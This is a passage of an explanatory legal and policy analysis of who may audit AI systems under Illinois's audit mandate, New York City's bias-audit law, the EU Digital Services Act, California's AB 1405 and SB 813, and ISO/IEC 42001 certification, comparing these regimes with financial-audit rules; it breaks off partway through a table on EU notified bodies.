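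The Illinois Act prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so lawyers may disagree about whether it covers commercial partnerships like the one between Anthropic and Accenture. The Act also does not restrict what other services an auditor may provide, so a firm could apparently help a developer write its framework and then audit compliance with it. American securities law bars financial auditors from many services that would leave them checking their own work. It also requires financial audit partners to rotate off a listed client after five years, while an AI auditor in Illinois may stay indefinitely.

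The Illinois Act entitles the auditor to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may impose security rules on this access, such as confidentiality, on-site review and limits on copying or taking notes. METR and similar evaluators, by contrast, have to negotiate for such access.

The auditor's report must contain:

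- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the authority of the senior staff in charge;
- a list of the people who worked on the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
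- the method and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It may remove trade secrets and material that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. State officials can request access, but the developer may redact what they see. The Act exempts any unredacted report held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, but gives the state no clear right to obtain one. PCAOB inspectors, by contrast, can read a financial auditor's working papers.

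Under the Illinois Act, only the Attorney General can sue over audit failures, for penalties of up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work. It also creates no license, registry or disciplinary board, so the state cannot revoke a bad auditor's right to practice. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026), a newspaper column, criticizes the statute for describing a profession that does not exist.

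Legislators knew about the gap. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, said nothing in an early draft would stop "my next-door neighbor" from becoming an auditor. Amendments then clarified who could do the work, but a representative of the trade group TechNet still objected that private auditors would make highly subjective judgments without national standards or certifications. The final text would exclude most people but admit someone who had run a small AI safety consultancy, with no further check.

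The audit requirement may also make the Illinois law more exposed to a federal legal challenge than its counterparts in California and New York, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Illinois would let developers comply with a designated federal regime instead, but only if that regime requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

### "Generally accepted auditing standards"

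Illinois requires its AI auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" (GAAS) to mean the AICPA's Statements on Auditing Standards. These cover audits of financial statements, mainly those of private companies, since the PCAOB has its own standards for listed ones.

Courts often give a technical phrase its technical meaning, but generally accepted auditing standards (GAAS) are an awkward fit for AI audits because an AI safety framework contains no financial statements. Accountants long summarized GAAS in ten short standards. Six would suit an AI audit: three on the auditor's training, independence and care, and three on planning, internal controls and evidence. The other four governed the report, and most of them dealt with accounting principles and disclosures, which have no equivalent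 in a safety framework.

A court would more likely give the words their ordinary meaning of standards that people who audit generally accept. Illinois calls for work "consistent with" the standards, which is looser than full compliance, and adds "best practices". Its competence clause mentions expertise in AI safety but not accounting. The phrase is therefore very unlikely to limit the work to licensed accountants.

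Under the ordinary meaning, it is hard to say which standards are generally accepted. Bos (2026) argued in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, testimony for the trade association NetChoice, that no generally accepted standards exist for frontier model safety and that developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors". Bos also objected to a ban on deploying models that pose "unreasonable" catastrophic risk and to a vague definition of child safety risk, but the enacted law contains neither. Bos's objection to the undefined phrase "meaningful human oversight" still applies.

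The NYU Stern Center replied that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and that the mandate should encourage new standards. It suggested that the emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. An auditor can check whether a company ran a test it promised in its framework, even though Bos is right that no settled method exists. The harder problem is that companies write their own promises. The NYU Stern Center points out that several existing frameworks are too vague to audit, with commitments that the developer "may" consult outside experts. A developer with a vague framework could pass more easily than one with precise commitments.

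Auditors can choose from several existing standards, including the accountants' attestation standards (SSAE) and the international standard ISAE 3000. The US Government Accountability Office's "generally accepted government auditing standards", known as the Yellow Book, cover performance audits, in which an auditor compares a program with stated criteria. The international guideline ISO 19011 covers audits of management systems.

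| Standard | Who may use it? | How well does it fit the Illinois audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Statements on Auditing Standards | Licensed accountants | Poorly, because they concern financial statements |
| SSAE | Licensed accountants in states that follow the model Act | Well, because they cover compliance with specified requirements, but they contain no AI criteria |
| ISAE 3000 | Anyone who meets its conditions on ethics, quality and skill | Well, with the same gap |
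| Yellow Book performance audits | Auditors with suitable skills, with or without an accounting license | Fairly well, though they were designed for public programs |
| ISO 19011 | Anyone | Well for the developer's procedures, less well for claims about risk |
| AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum | AI evaluators | Close to the subject, but too new for general acceptance |

An accounting firm would probably choose an SSAE examination, and an AI laboratory would do better with ISAE 3000 if it can meet the conditions. The laboratory's position is slightly unusual in Illinois, where the *Illinois Public Accounting Act* reserves opinions on financial statements to licensed accountants. The Act's definition of a "report" covers only financial statements, which makes it narrower than the model Act's definition. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Accountancy activities* section, only licensed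 or registered accountants may perform SSAE engagements "using the CPA title", so on a plain reading, a laboratory that never uses the title could perform one. The Illinois CPA Society's older *SB 899 Accounting Act Update Fact Sheet* is stricter and states that generally only accountants in accounting firms may perform SSAE engagements.

Any of these standards would still need criteria specific to AI. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, from the AI audit firm BABL AI, argues that the accountants' general framework works but that the field lacks the right content for it. That framework distinguishes the party responsible for the subject, the party that commissions the work, the practitioner and the intended users. Illinois gives the developer two of these roles, and the developer also writes the framework that supplies most of the criteria. Danielle Supkis Cheek told the Journal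 of Accountancy that in voluntary AI engagements the vendor first works out which risks it wants to reduce, which helps determine the criteria. Supkis Cheek calls this process "scope negotiation". A company cannot negotiate the scope of its statutory audit in this way.

The standards may also conflict with the Act's security rules. Accounting and assurance standards require auditors to record enough for an experienced outsider to understand what they did and why. If a developer bans note-taking, the auditor may be unable to meet that requirement. The parties could keep the notes on the developer's premises, but then the auditor would depend on the audited company for its own records.

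### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to tools that score or select job candidates and substantially assist or replace human decisions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. No one who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor, may audit it.

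New York City prescribes the calculations for a bias audit under Local Law 144. For a tool that selects people, the auditor compares selection rates using the same ratio as the four-fifths rule, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. A ratio of 0.5 does not make the tool unlawful under Local Law 144, although the employer might still face a discrimination claim. The auditor gives no opinion, so the result is closer to an accountant's agreed-upon procedures report than to a statutory audit.

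Researchers led by Lucas Wright at Cornell University checked 391 employers and found only 18 reports of these audits. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer largely decides for itself whether its tool plays a big enough part in hiring to need an audit. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The tools may be that fair, or employers with worse results may have concluded that the law did not apply to them.

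The city's enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Both this review and the Cornell study concentrated on employers, and no public body routinely checks whether the auditors calculated their results correctly.

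### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union has come much closer to the statutory model. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers their duties under the Act, including how they assess and reduce the risks of their recommendation algorithms, and any commitments under official codes of conduct.

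The EU imposes stricter independence rules than Illinois does. The auditor must not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months after it. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years or accept a fee that depends on the result. It must also have proven objectivity and risk management expertise. A European Commission regulation sets out how to analyze audit risk and requires reasonable assurance.

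The auditor does not need to be an approved statutory auditor, and the Audit Directive's approval and inspection system does not apply to this work, even when an accounting firm performs it. Large accounting firms did much of the first round of audits, but X hired the consultancy FTI Consulting, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, hired the AI company Holistic AI. A platform that receives anything less than a positive opinion must respond within a month, either by adopting the auditor's recommendations or by explaining why it will not.

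Reviews of the first reports, which the platforms published in late 2024, were mixed. Some auditors identified specific failures, and several platforms received a negative overall opinion. The overall opinion is not very informative on its own, because a negative conclusion on a single duty makes it negative. Critics objected that auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own definitions and benchmarks, especially where the law uses open terms such as "systemic risk". Auditors also withheld some conclusions on matters that the Commission was already investigating. Prescribed opinions and strict independence rules did not make up for the missing criteria, and Illinois will have the same problem with fewer rules.

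### When a financial auditor uses an AI evaluator's work

An AI evaluator can contribute to a statutory audit without being allowed to sign it. Suppose a bank uses an AI model to estimate its future loan losses and records an allowance of $200 million. Its financial auditor needs to know whether that figure is reasonable and hires an evaluator to test the model.

In most countries that use the International Standards on Auditing, the evaluator would be an "auditor's expert" under ISA 620. The standard covers people and organizations with expertise outside accounting and auditing. The auditor must:

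1. decide whether the audit needs such an expert;
2. assess the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity;
3. learn enough about the field to set the task and judge the result;
4. agree with the expert on the scope of the work and each side's responsibilities;
5. evaluate the findings, including any significant assumptions, methods and source data.

If the evaluator finds that actual losses run 8 percent above the model's predictions, the allowance should be about $216 million. If the auditor has decided that an error of $10 million would matter to investors, the $16 million shortfall is too large to ignore. The auditor, not the evaluator, decides what the 8 percent means for the accounts. A general measure of the model's abilities, such as METR's time horizon, would be almost useless here, even if METR had measured it well.

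If the bank had hired the evaluator itself, the auditor would treat the evaluator as management's expert under ISA 500 and would have to consider the bank's influence on the findings. New international ethics rules, which start to apply in December 2026, bar accountants from using an outside expert's work if they cannot establish that the expert is competent and objective. For audits, the rules also require accountants to ask about the expert's financial interests and relationships with the client. An evaluator's close ties to an AI company could matter if that company were the client.

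ISA 402 applies when a company outsources part of its accounting process. If a vendor's AI system handles a retailer's invoices, the retailer's auditor often relies on a report from the vendor's own auditor. A type 1 report covers the design of the vendor's controls on one date. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, so only a type 2 report can justify relying on them throughout the year. The retailer's auditor must be satisfied with the other auditor's competence, independence and standards, and must test any checks that the vendor expects the retailer to perform. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot replace the report because it does not establish whether the system recorded invoices correctly.

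The PCAOB has similar rules for listed companies, with AS 1210 covering outside specialists and AS 2601 covering service organizations. One difference is that the PCAOB treats information technology as a specialized area of auditing, so it excludes technology experts from its definition of a specialist and requires the auditor to supervise them as members of the audit team. An evaluator who tests a loan-loss model might count as a statistician, and therefore a specialist, or as a technology expert, who would be supervised much more closely.

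As under ISAE 3000, using an expert does not reduce the auditor's responsibility, and ISA 620 normally forbids any mention of the expert in a clean audit report. The PCAOB lets a lead auditor divide responsibility with another accounting firm and disclose the split, but that firm must itself be registered if it plays a substantial part in the audit. An AI evaluator has no registration that could be revoked, so if auditors could give it part of the responsibility, nobody with a license would be responsible for that part of the opinion.

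### Sustainability reporting as a precedent

The European Union has already had to decide who may check company reports on a subject where accountants have the assurance experience but others often have the technical knowledge. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, adopted in 2022, requires large companies to obtain an assurance opinion on their reports about matters such as emissions and working conditions. Statutory auditors may give this opinion, and each member state may also allow "independent assurance services providers" that are not auditors to do so. France took this option, while Italy reserved the work for auditors.

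A provider must hold accreditation for the work and meet requirements equivalent to those in the Audit Directive. The equivalence extends to:

- training and examination;
- continuing education;
- quality assurance;
- ethics, independence, objectivity and confidentiality;
- appointment and dismissal;
- investigations and sanctions;
- the organization of the provider's work, including staff, resources and client records;
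- reporting of irregularities.

The directive exempted providers already suitably accredited at the start of 2024 from the initial training and examination, but still required them to acquire the necessary knowledge through continuing education. This let experienced firms keep working while the new rules took effect. An AI audit law could treat established evaluators the same way. METR could then sign an AI audit without becoming an accounting firm, but it would face inspections and sanctions that SB 315 does not provide for.

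The EU has since narrowed the market for these opinions. In April 2025 it postponed reporting by two years for companies that had not yet started. A further revision in early 2026 limited the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, which removed at least four-fifths of those originally covered. The revision also dropped the planned move from limited to reasonable assurance and postponed the deadline for a common EU limited-assurance standard from October 2026 to July 2027. Member states may still admit providers that are not auditors, under the same equivalence conditions, but technical firms have less reason to qualify because they would have far fewer clients to share the cost.

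## Registration and designation of AI auditors in California

From 2029, anyone who joins a public list may audit AI systems in California for compliance with state law. Licensed accountants on the list can mostly follow their own profession's rules instead of the state's. The European Union was more demanding when it let technical firms into sustainability assurance, because it required them to meet standards equivalent to an auditor's.

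Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), AB 1405 sets up a registry of auditors, and SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are assessors whose expertise the state recognizes. The Government Operations Agency will run both.

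| | AB 1405: registration | SB 813: designation |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it? | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029 | Nobody |
| What must the agency do? | Open the registry by January 1, 2029 | Publish criteria by January 1, 2028 |
| Does the agency check competence before entry? | No | Yes, against its own criteria |
| What does the state decline to endorse? | The auditor | Any AI system or model |
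| How can an auditor lose the status? | Removal, after notice and a chance to put things right | Suspension or termination, under procedures the agency has yet to write |

### What counts as a covered AI audit

The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that an organization has set up for an AI system or model and that "are necessary for compliance with state law".

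According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an earlier draft covered only audits that a state statute required, and at the time there were none. The final version drops that limit. For example, if a hospital hires a consultant to check whether the access controls on its AI note-taking tool satisfy California's medical privacy law, the consultant will apparently have to register from 2029, even though no statute requires the audit.

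AB 1405 does not define "audit", so the limits of its scope are unclear. Law firms often review their clients' compliance, but the Act has a special track only for accountants, not for lawyers. Read literally, the ban would cover even a company's own internal auditors, since it applies to any "person" who conducts a covered AI audit. A court would probably not apply it to them, because the registry is for "AI auditors", whom the Act defines as those who assess a system on behalf of a third party.

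SB 1119, which Newsom signed a day later, provides the clearest example of a covered AI audit. It requires operators of companion chatbots to submit to independent audits of how they protect children. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) call it the only American law to require such audits in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. The law's definition of a child safety audit, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), closely follows AB 1405's definition of a covered AI audit.

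Yet the auditors of children's chatbots under SB 1119 may not have to register. AB 1405 must not "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" an audit that another law requires, if that law becomes operative before AB 1405's "effective dates". SB 1119's main child-safety duties begin on July 1, 2027, after AB 1405 takes effect in January 2027 but before its ban on unregistered audits begins in 2029. If the 2029 date counts, these auditors could stay off the registry, which would be a strange result. The Legislature more likely wanted to prevent a bottleneck than to exempt these auditors, because the agency may open the registry as late as the day the ban begins.

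### What registered auditors must file and do

To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and gives the agency its business name, its contact details, the California laws under which it audits, any certifications or accreditations, and a description of its services of up to 500 words. It must also file a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies, such as those of ISO, NIST or the accountancy bodies, and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The auditor may redact trade secrets. The agency publishes the file, and the auditor has 90 days to update it after a material change.

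The fee could be high. It cannot exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme, but the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that the 2025 version would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that far more easily than a small nonprofit, so small nonprofits' participation may depend largely on whether the state subsidizes the registry.

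After each covered AI audit, the auditor must give the audited company a report that contains:

- the scope and objectives of the audit;
- the results, with the documentation needed to support them;
- measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, if appropriate;
- a description of whether the company has adopted and followed internal safety standards that fall within the audit's scope;
- the limitations of the audit, including matters in scope that the auditor did not assess and material gaps in evidence or access;
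- a signed and dated statement that the audit met the Act's requirements.

Apollo Research had to negotiate with OpenAI for the right to explain publicly what limited its work. A registered auditor in California will have a legal duty to describe such limits, but only in a report to the company. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. Illinois, by contrast, requires a developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of its audit.

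The auditor must keep everything it gave the company, and the documentation behind its results, for at least ten years. That is three years longer than California's minimum for financial audit working papers.

The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor may not accept an engagement if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although reasonable pay for the audit does not count. It may not evaluate its own work, so a firm cannot design a developer's controls and then audit them. Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the company while auditing it, and the auditor may not assign anyone who held a relevant post there in the previous 12 months. The 2025 draft would also have barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit, but the final Act lets them take a job there as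 soon as the audit ends.

Any violation by a registered auditor is a ground for removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give written notice and a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem or contest the decision. Members of the public can report misconduct on the agency's website, and auditors may not stop their employees from doing so or retaliate against those who do. The agency may investigate these reports, but the Act does not provide for routine inspections like the PCAOB's. It also sets no penalty for working unregistered, though the Attorney General could probably sue under California's unfair competition law, which covers any unlawful business practice.

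### Why registration falls short of a license

From 2029, auditors will have to be registered to sell or perform a covered AI audit, and in that respect registration works like a license. But AB 1405 does not require an examination, a degree or a period of experience, and an auditor with no certifications could leave that part of the form blank. It also gives the agency no express power to reject an auditor who files the right documents and pays the fee.

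The Act requires the people on an audit to collectively have the knowledge, skills and abilities to perform it, including any specialized expertise, but the agency is unlikely to check whether they do until somebody complains.

AB 1405 creates compulsory registration rather than a license, although it lets California exclude bad auditors, which Illinois cannot do. The agency could bring registration closer to licensing by adopting further professional standards, which the Act allows. It probably could not use this power to require an entrance examination, because the standards apply to auditors who have already registered.

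Customers may well mistake registration for state endorsement. The agency's website must prominently disclose that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement by the state. An auditor's advertisements for covered AI audits must show the registration number but need not repeat the disclaimer.

### The accountants' track

Licensed accountants must register like other AI auditors, but AB 1405 treats them as meeting its report and independence rules if they comply with the state's Accountancy Act and the AICPA's code of conduct and attestation standards. Their reports must still address the subject matter that AB 1405 requires. This treatment applies to accountants licensed in California, out-of-state accountants with the right to practice there, and accounting firms, including their partners and employees. The ten-year retention rule and whistleblower protections apply to them in full.

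Accountants also have a separate disciplinary process. If the agency determines that an accountant in good standing has violated the Act, it must notify the accountant and the California Board of Accountancy. The Board then investigates under its existing procedures and reports its findings to the agency. The agency's power to investigate complaints has an exception for these cases, so it is unclear how the agency would establish a violation. It is also unclear whether the agency could remove an accountant from the registry if the Board decided to do nothing.

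One argument for this arrangement is that it avoids duplicate oversight. CalMatters' *California Board of Accountancy* lists the Board as an opponent of the earlier bill, which had no accountants' track. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations, the Board warned legislators of overlapping oversight and extra costs. Under the final Act, accountants can follow one set of professional standards and answer mainly to their existing regulator. That regulator can also impose a heavier penalty, because an accountant who loses a license loses the right to do much of an accountant's work, while an evaluator removed from the registry can still test models. Accountants have also passed an entry check, which AB 1405 does not require of anyone else.

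But that check covers accounting, not AI, and an accountant meets the Act's competence rule by following the AICPA's code. The code requires competence, but a client's complaint about a poor AI audit goes to a board that specializes in accountancy. The track also puts the same service under two sets of rules. AB 1405 bars other auditors from evaluating controls they materially designed, while the AICPA's code often deals with conflicts by weighing the threat and applying safeguards.

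Because AB 1405 treats accountants as meeting all of its independence and competence requirements, they also appear to be exempt from any professional standards that the agency adds to those requirements. This exemption is much harder to defend than leaving discipline to the Board, which makes sense. If an accounting firm caused a scandal over AI audits in 2030, for example, the agency might respond with a stricter standard that applied to every auditor except accountants.

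### Designation under SB 813

SB 813 offers recognition to auditors who can demonstrate expertise in advance. In the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, an IVO is an AI auditor that the agency has designated as having "demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. When the agency writes its criteria, it must at least consider whether an IVO:

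- can assess the risks of a system or model in operation and identify suitable metrics and methods;
- employs or otherwise engages people with enough technical expertise;
- manages its conflicts of interest, which means it may charge the assessed company market rates but may not let payment depend on the result;
- is independent of that company, with no operational or managerial dependence on it.

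Applicants must also describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods they propose to use, so the agency checks their competence before designating them. The agency will decide how rigorous this check is, with advice from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The industry will therefore help decide who is fit to assess it, though it also employs many of the people who understand the technology.

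The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, which must account for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding. An IVO may redact sensitive material but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

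SB 813 does not require any company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Evaluators without a designation may do the same work if they register where AB 1405 requires it. The main benefit of designation is probably reputation, although courts may also consider as evidence an audit performed to a standard identified under SB 813.

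AB 1405 disclaims any state endorsement of the auditor, whereas SB 813 disclaims state endorsement of "any AI system or model". SB 813 could hardly disclaim endorsement of the IVO, because designation is an official finding that the IVO has expertise. A developer could truthfully advertise that a state-designated organization had assessed its chatbot, and many customers would take this to mean that the state considered the chatbot safe.

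The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier draft in which a seven-member commission would have written two standards. One was a minimum standard for legal compliance, and the other was an advanced standard, which IVOs would have applied, for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. The Legislature removed the commission and both standards, so California will recognize expert assessors without prescribing what they should measure.

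### Three assessments under the two laws

If Apollo Research tested an unreleased model for scheming, the test would almost certainly not be a covered AI audit, because it would examine the model's behavior rather than the developer's controls. This would be true even if the developer had promised outside testing in its published safety framework. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, but a tester who carries out a promised safeguard is not auditing it. If Apollo also reported on whether the developer had kept its promises, that part of the work would look much more like an audit.

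Apollo might want designation as an IVO instead, since IVOs assess risk, but SB 813 is not well drafted for such a laboratory. Its criteria refer to systems "in operation", which an unreleased model may not be. It also defines an IVO as an auditor that conducts covered audits, but does not require IVOs to audit legal compliance to register. That exemption suggests that the Legislature wanted to admit organizations that only test models.

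Reviewing a company's published safety framework may require registration, depending on what the reviewer examines. Reviewers who check inside the company whether staff follow the framework are assessing processes that SB 53 makes compulsory, so they will very probably have to register. This applies even if they work for free, because the ban covers conducting an audit as well as selling one. Reviewers who only read the framework and publish criticism are not assessing any controls in use, and a ban on their work would raise the same free-speech problem as Oregon's fine against Mats Järlström. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are somewhere in between. METR saw internal evidence, but it judged whether Anthropic's claims about danger were sound, not whether the company had complied with California law. METR would have a good argument for not registering, though registering would be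 safer.

An auditor who checks a San Francisco developer's framework for the annual Illinois audit will probably have to register in California from 2029, unless AB 1405's exception for audits under earlier laws extends to the laws of other states. "State law" in a California statute presumably means California law, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the Illinois law largely mirrors California's, so the auditor would be examining many controls that California also requires.

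A body that certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001 can most likely continue without registering under AB 1405. Its audits of internal processes resemble what AB 1405 defines, but California does not require companies to follow the standard, so a control is not necessary for compliance with state law merely because the standard calls for it. That could change if a developer wrote its ISO controls into its SB 53 framework, because it would then have a legal duty to follow them, or if the certification body sold its audit as proof of compliance with California law. Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 treats an ISO certificate as a substitute for registration or designation, though SB 813 directs the agency to let existing audit reports count toward its requirements where practicable.

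### Are the standards mature enough?

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called the 2025 version of AB 1405 premature. They argued that it required audits before comprehensive standards, qualified auditors or clear oversight existed, and that these audits would be expensive and inconsistent and might damage trust in auditing. Their letter, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described the AI auditing ecosystem as "virtually non-existent". The Business Software Alliance, another trade association, made a similar objection in 2025. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Alliance also opposed the bills that Newsom signed, arguing that they would create a separate California regime while national and international standards were still developing.

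TechEquity Action, an advocacy group and supporter, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a new field needs structure and standards to grow. Oakland Privacy, another supporter, expected people to move into auditing once there was a market for it, and thought a registry would help companies find them. The Assembly committee read the Chamber's letter as an argument for a framework, because the Chamber had asked for independent professionals with certified credentials, a duty of confidentiality and legal consequences for misconduct.

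The final version of AB 1405 meets that request only in part. It sets consequences for misconduct but does not require credentials. It also omits the 2025 draft's duty of confidentiality, so companies will have to rely on their contracts. Auditors must follow widely recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which may mean very little for frontier models at first. The critics were right that the standards are immature, but that is a better argument against compulsory audits, which neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 imposes, than against a registry with rules on conflicts of interest.

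The critics may still have reason to worry, since Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws are a first step toward an ecosystem with "more required or expected audits". At least one large developer, OpenAI, is comfortable with that prospect. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane announced the company's support for both bills and called for mandatory national safety requirements.

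TechNet objected to SB 813 mainly because other states were designing similar schemes with different assumptions, so developers might face several incompatible sets of "best practices". It cited a proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut's SB 5. McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the country, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with an independent verification law for AI, after Connecticut and Virginia. But Connecticut has only a pilot and Virginia only a study, and either state could still decide against a permanent scheme.

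## Accreditation, certification and notified bodies

California's Government Operations Agency will decide whether an assessor has enough expertise to become an independent verification organization. In product safety, accreditation bodies usually make that kind of decision. For example, an engineer who tests electric kettles needs no personal license, but a retailer can check whether an accreditation body has assessed the laboratory.

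### From the standard to the buyer

A standards organization such as ISO publishes requirements but does not issue certificates or approve the firms that do. Certifiers check companies and products against the standard, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers, partly by watching their auditors at work.

Accreditation bodies from different countries assess one another against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. Those that pass sign an arrangement to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent, so a buyer in Tokyo can rely on a certificate from London without investigating the certifier. Each signatory is recognized only for certain fields, and the buyer should check that these include AI management systems. The arrangement binds only the accreditation bodies, so a government that requires a local certificate need not accept a foreign one unless it has agreed to,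 usually by treaty.

EU law allows each member state only one national accreditation body, and the British government has likewise appointed only UKAS. In the United States, several private accreditation bodies compete.

An unaccredited firm can legally sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and a customer may not notice that the firm is unaccredited, because its certificates have a seal and cite the same standard as those from accredited firms. The customer can check by looking for an accreditation body's mark and then searching a public database, such as UKAS's CertCheck.

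### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Suppose a company sells software that summarizes medical records and wants a certificate for its AI management system. The process is roughly as follows:

1. The company decides which products, sites and activities the system will cover. It assesses the risks and goes through the standard's list of 38 controls, giving reasons for any it leaves out.
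2. The certifier's auditors read the documents to see whether the company is ready for a full audit.
3. The auditors carry out the full audit. The company must correct any major failure to meet the standard before it can have a certificate.
4. Someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate.
5. If a yearly check shows that the company no longer meets the standard, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate. The company needs a new full audit to renew it.

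ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs certifiers of every kind of management system, and its rules on conflicts of interest are stricter than those in the Illinois audit law. A certifier may not sell consultancy on management systems. If it has carried out a company's internal audits, it should wait at least two years before certifying that company. But the company still chooses and pays its certifier, and a certifier with a reputation for refusing certificates may lose customers.

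An auditor who is good at assessing a factory's quality controls may know nothing about training data. ISO and its partner organization, the IEC, therefore published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, which adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, including what audit teams must know about AI and how long an audit should take. Schellman issued Anthropic's certificate about six months before the standard was published. The American body ANAB had accredited Schellman, but there was not yet a finished international standard for AI certifiers that ANAB could apply.

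UKAS reported in September 2025 that seven certifiers, including Schellman and the British Standards Institution (BSI), were close to completing its accreditation process for ISO/IEC 42001. Another 12 had applications in progress. UKAS had formed a committee to define good certification in this field and had contracted AI specialists. Its assessors were observing audits in the UK, the United States, China and India. This is a serious check, but it also means that UKAS was learning the subject at about the same time as the certifiers it was judging.

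### What the certificate means

The certificate is the certifier's statement that a named organization operates an AI management system that conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 within a stated scope. If the medical software company also sells a diagnostic chatbot but left it out of the scope, the certificate does not apply to the chatbot.

The certificate does not mean that a product within its scope is safe either. Suppose the software omits a patient's allergy from 2 percent of its summaries. An auditor would check whether the company had looked for such errors, assessed the consequences for patients, made someone responsible and recorded a decision. If the company did all this and its managers accepted the 2 percent rate under their own risk criteria, the auditor might have no grounds to refuse the certificate, even though a hospital might find that rate unacceptable. Developers can also replace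 a model several times between the auditors' yearly visits.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to forbid their clients from putting the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or using it in any other way that suggests the product itself conforms. A company may advertise that its management system is certified, but not that its software is certified.

Accredited bodies that assess products work under other standards, ISO/IEC 17065 for product certifiers and ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories. Laboratories must show that their methods are valid and estimate the uncertainty of their results. An AI evaluator could in principle seek accreditation as a laboratory for one test, such as measuring how often a model complies with a defined set of dangerous requests. Accreditation would give buyers good reason to trust the measurement, but they would still have to judge whether those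 requests resemble what a real attacker would try.

### Which AI systems need a notified body

The European Union requires outside assessment of some products and reserves the work for notified bodies, organizations that a member state has authorized to assess products against EU law. The EU AI Act uses them for some of the systems it classes as high-risk. The Act took effect in August 2024, but most of its high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, partly because the standards and national assessment arrangements were late.

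| AI system | Who assesses it before sale? | When do the high-risk rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorization and emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied the official standards or specifications and chooses to assess itself | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems for hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and other listed uses | The provider itself | December 2, 2027 |
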